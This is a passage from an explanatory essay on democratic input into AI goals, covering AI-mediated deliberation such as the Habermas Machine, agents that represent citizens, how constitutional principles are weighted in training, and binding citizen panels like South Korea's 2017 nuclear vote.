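Even the larger forums involve a tiny share of the people affected. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, has argued that it is difficult to simultaneously give everyone an equal voice, include large numbers of people and have them think carefully. An election can include everyone equally but doesn't require much thought. In a deliberative poll, participants have an equal voice and think carefully about the issues, but there is only room for a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

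Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider whether AI could ease this trade-off. They focus on the Habermas Machine, an AI system that some of them helped build and test in a 2024 study. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised how people reach mutual understanding by talking.

Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the most promising drafts. The members then rank these, criticise the winner, and rank a set of revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

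Participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than those of human mediators, and they rated revised statements more highly than initial ones. Groups were less divided on the issue afterwards. The researchers found similar shifts on some topics in a representative sample of the United Kingdom's population. The initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

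People can agree on a statement and still disagree about what to do. If residents used the machine to discuss the junction from earlier, they might all endorse "signals should be safe and convenient for everyone", but an engineer couldn't use that statement to set the pedestrian's weight $w$.

Someone also chose the machine's objective. An earlier version could be set to maximize average approval or to consider only the most dissatisfied member, and its designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. Tessler and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind, which built the machine, worry that people may not trust a mediator whose workings they cannot follow. They want developers to monitor whether it stays fair, and they think much empirical, technical and theoretical work remains.

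### Agents that speak for people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that take part in a discussion on people's behalf. Each agent interviews one person about an issue, then argues for that person's views to other people's agents while another model drafts a policy.

The researchers developed the process with simulated people, using a language model to write their life stories from US demographic data. In 1,000 trial discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the representatives agreed so readily that every discussion ended as early as the rules allowed. So the researchers changed the topic to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for another.

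Across nearly 6,000 of these budget discussions, simulated people got a result closer to their own preferences when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those running on Claude Opus 5. In a real process, a citizen's influence could therefore depend on how well they write prompts and which model they can afford.

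Next, 746 real people each tried three processes: discussing a budget directly with four AI agents, sending an agent to discuss it for them, and giving their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, they rated direct discussion 7.6, sending an agent 6.9 and the single model 6.1.

Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from the most favourable of their three satisfaction measures, and their results on the other two imply about 58% and 40%. Every process also combined each participant's views with those of simulated people, so the resulting budgets did not represent any real public.

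A more basic objection to using simulated citizens is that they cannot authorise anything. Only people entitled to decide can do that, and a character invented by a language model is not one of them. Better predictions would not solve this, just as a pollster who could forecast every election perfectly would still have no right to cancel one. Enríquez and colleagues want to keep language models "at arm's length" from formal democratic decisions, partly because deliberation can change people's minds or help them understand one another only if they take part themselves.

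An agent that represents a real person has a better claim, because people already authorise lawyers and proxies to act for them. But the person must be able to see what the agent did and overrule it. One participant complained that their agent "was steamrolled", and another felt they had no agency after the short interview.

People may be willing to hand over this power. In surveys described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, though answering a survey question is very different from appointing a representative.

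Anthis and colleagues recommend using their agents to amplify human input, not replace it. Simulated people also seem useful for rehearsals. An organiser could discover that long messages win, limit how much each agent may write, and then invite real people.

### From a principle to a reward

Under the public constitution in Anthropic's experiment, a chatbot should give the friendliest response and also an honest one. These principles can conflict, for example when a user shares a bad poem. Participants voted on each principle separately, so they never decided which should prevail. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model.

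The training method indirectly determines how much weight each principle gets. In constitutional AI, the software typically draws one principle at random for each comparison, and a model judges which of two answers fits it better. A principle that appears more often therefore has more influence, much as if it had a larger coefficient in a reward function. The word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's standard constitution. The researchers removed repetition from the public constitution to avoid arbitrarily giving any idea extra weight. This made the weights roughly equal, but the public had not voted for equal weights.

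*C3AI* describes earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. But specific principles are harder to agree on, and Anthropic's consensus rule would have filtered out many of the divisive ones.

OpenAI's method has the opposite weakness. A participant who prefers one answer to another makes a precise choice, but many general rules could explain it. OpenAI concedes that deciding whether such judgements support a broader change to the Spec "is not an exact science". It still has to train its models to follow any new wording.

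A public process could combine the two methods, much as courts clarify general rules by deciding cases. Participants could agree on principles, apply them to difficult examples, and then compare answers from models trained on different versions of the principles. Huang and colleagues suggest parts of this, including showing people examples of a model's behaviour and asking them to judge particular cases.

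Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports bringing the result back to the participants. The wider public also has no obvious way to report problems after release. Dai and colleagues propose a public reporting system, and they know of none like it in mainstream use.

### From advice to a decision that binds

None of the three companies promised to follow the public's recommendations. On the Democracy Levels described earlier, all three exercises are at about L1, where the public informs a decision that managers make.

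Governments have mostly asked for advice as well. Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, but its recommendations were not binding. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the lab's October 2025 deliberative poll on proposals in Colorado's AI law, which had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* credits the Danish Board of Technology and Britain's Sciencewise programme with making citizen deliberation a regular part of technology policy, though neither could compel a minister to act.

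In 2017, South Korea's government gave a citizens' panel much more influence over nuclear power. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned to cancel two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The government paused construction and said it would follow the panel's decision. Over about a month, 471 citizens studied the arguments, questioned experts from both sides and met for a final weekend of discussion. More than a third of the panel was undecided at the start. In the final vote, 59.5% chose to finish the reactors, and the government resumed construction.

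Moon's promise was political, not legal, so he could have broken it. But he had made it publicly before anyone knew the result, and the panel chose the option he had campaigned against. OpenAI made no comparable promise before its survey, so it could reject the participants' views on erotica without breaking its word.

The Korean panel also had an advantage over AI companies' participants, because everyone could see whether construction resumed. A company required to train a "respectful" chatbot could claim to have complied whatever the chatbot did. A binding decision about an AI system would need to be specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, it could require an agent to get the user's approval before making a payment.

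Public consultation has also changed an algorithm's objective directly. In the early 2000s, the US system for allocating donated kidneys weighed time on the waiting list and the years of life a recipient would probably gain. Critics objected that this could disadvantage older patients and overlook medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates debated the trade-offs over many rounds, and the national transplant network adopted a formula with ten variables.

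Of these cases, this one is the closest to choosing a reward function, and it suggests that people without technical training can contribute to one. The participants worked with a body that had the authority to change the formula, and they could see the terms they were arguing about. They were consulted, but the network made the final decision. According to Tessler and colleagues, the process took 20 years.

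### Competence, cost and speed

The evidence that the public can set an AI system's goals is encouraging but narrow. Participants in the forum on AI agents distinguished between low-risk and high-risk tasks and named a safeguard that would change their minds. The Korean panel reached a clear decision on a highly technical subject. In Anthropic's experiment, a model trained on principles from the public performed about as well as one trained on a developer's principles and had less measured bias.

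However, none of the three companies' exercises asked people to choose between reward functions after seeing the likely effects of each. Pinterest's tests would suit such an exercise, in which participants could decide whether 0.23% more revenue was worth a 6.29% fall in the rate of purchases and similar actions. This would show much more about the public's ability to set an objective than asking whether a chatbot should be respectful.

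Deliberation costs more than a survey because it requires recruiting a representative group, preparing balanced materials and paying people for their time. Enríquez and colleagues note that the need for facilitators and venues usually limits deliberative polls to a few hundred people, although Stanford's online platform reduces some of these costs by moderating discussions with software. The Korean process cost about 4.6 billion won, or roughly $4 million. That is about four times Brundage and colleagues' very loose estimate for a moderate-assurance audit of a frontier AI company, but a small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

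Speed is a harder constraint. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that, given a few years, the right approach would be to hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly, but that there may not be enough time. The Korean government received a recommendation about three months after setting up its committee. That is fast enough for setting general aims and limits, but too slow for approving every change to a reward function.
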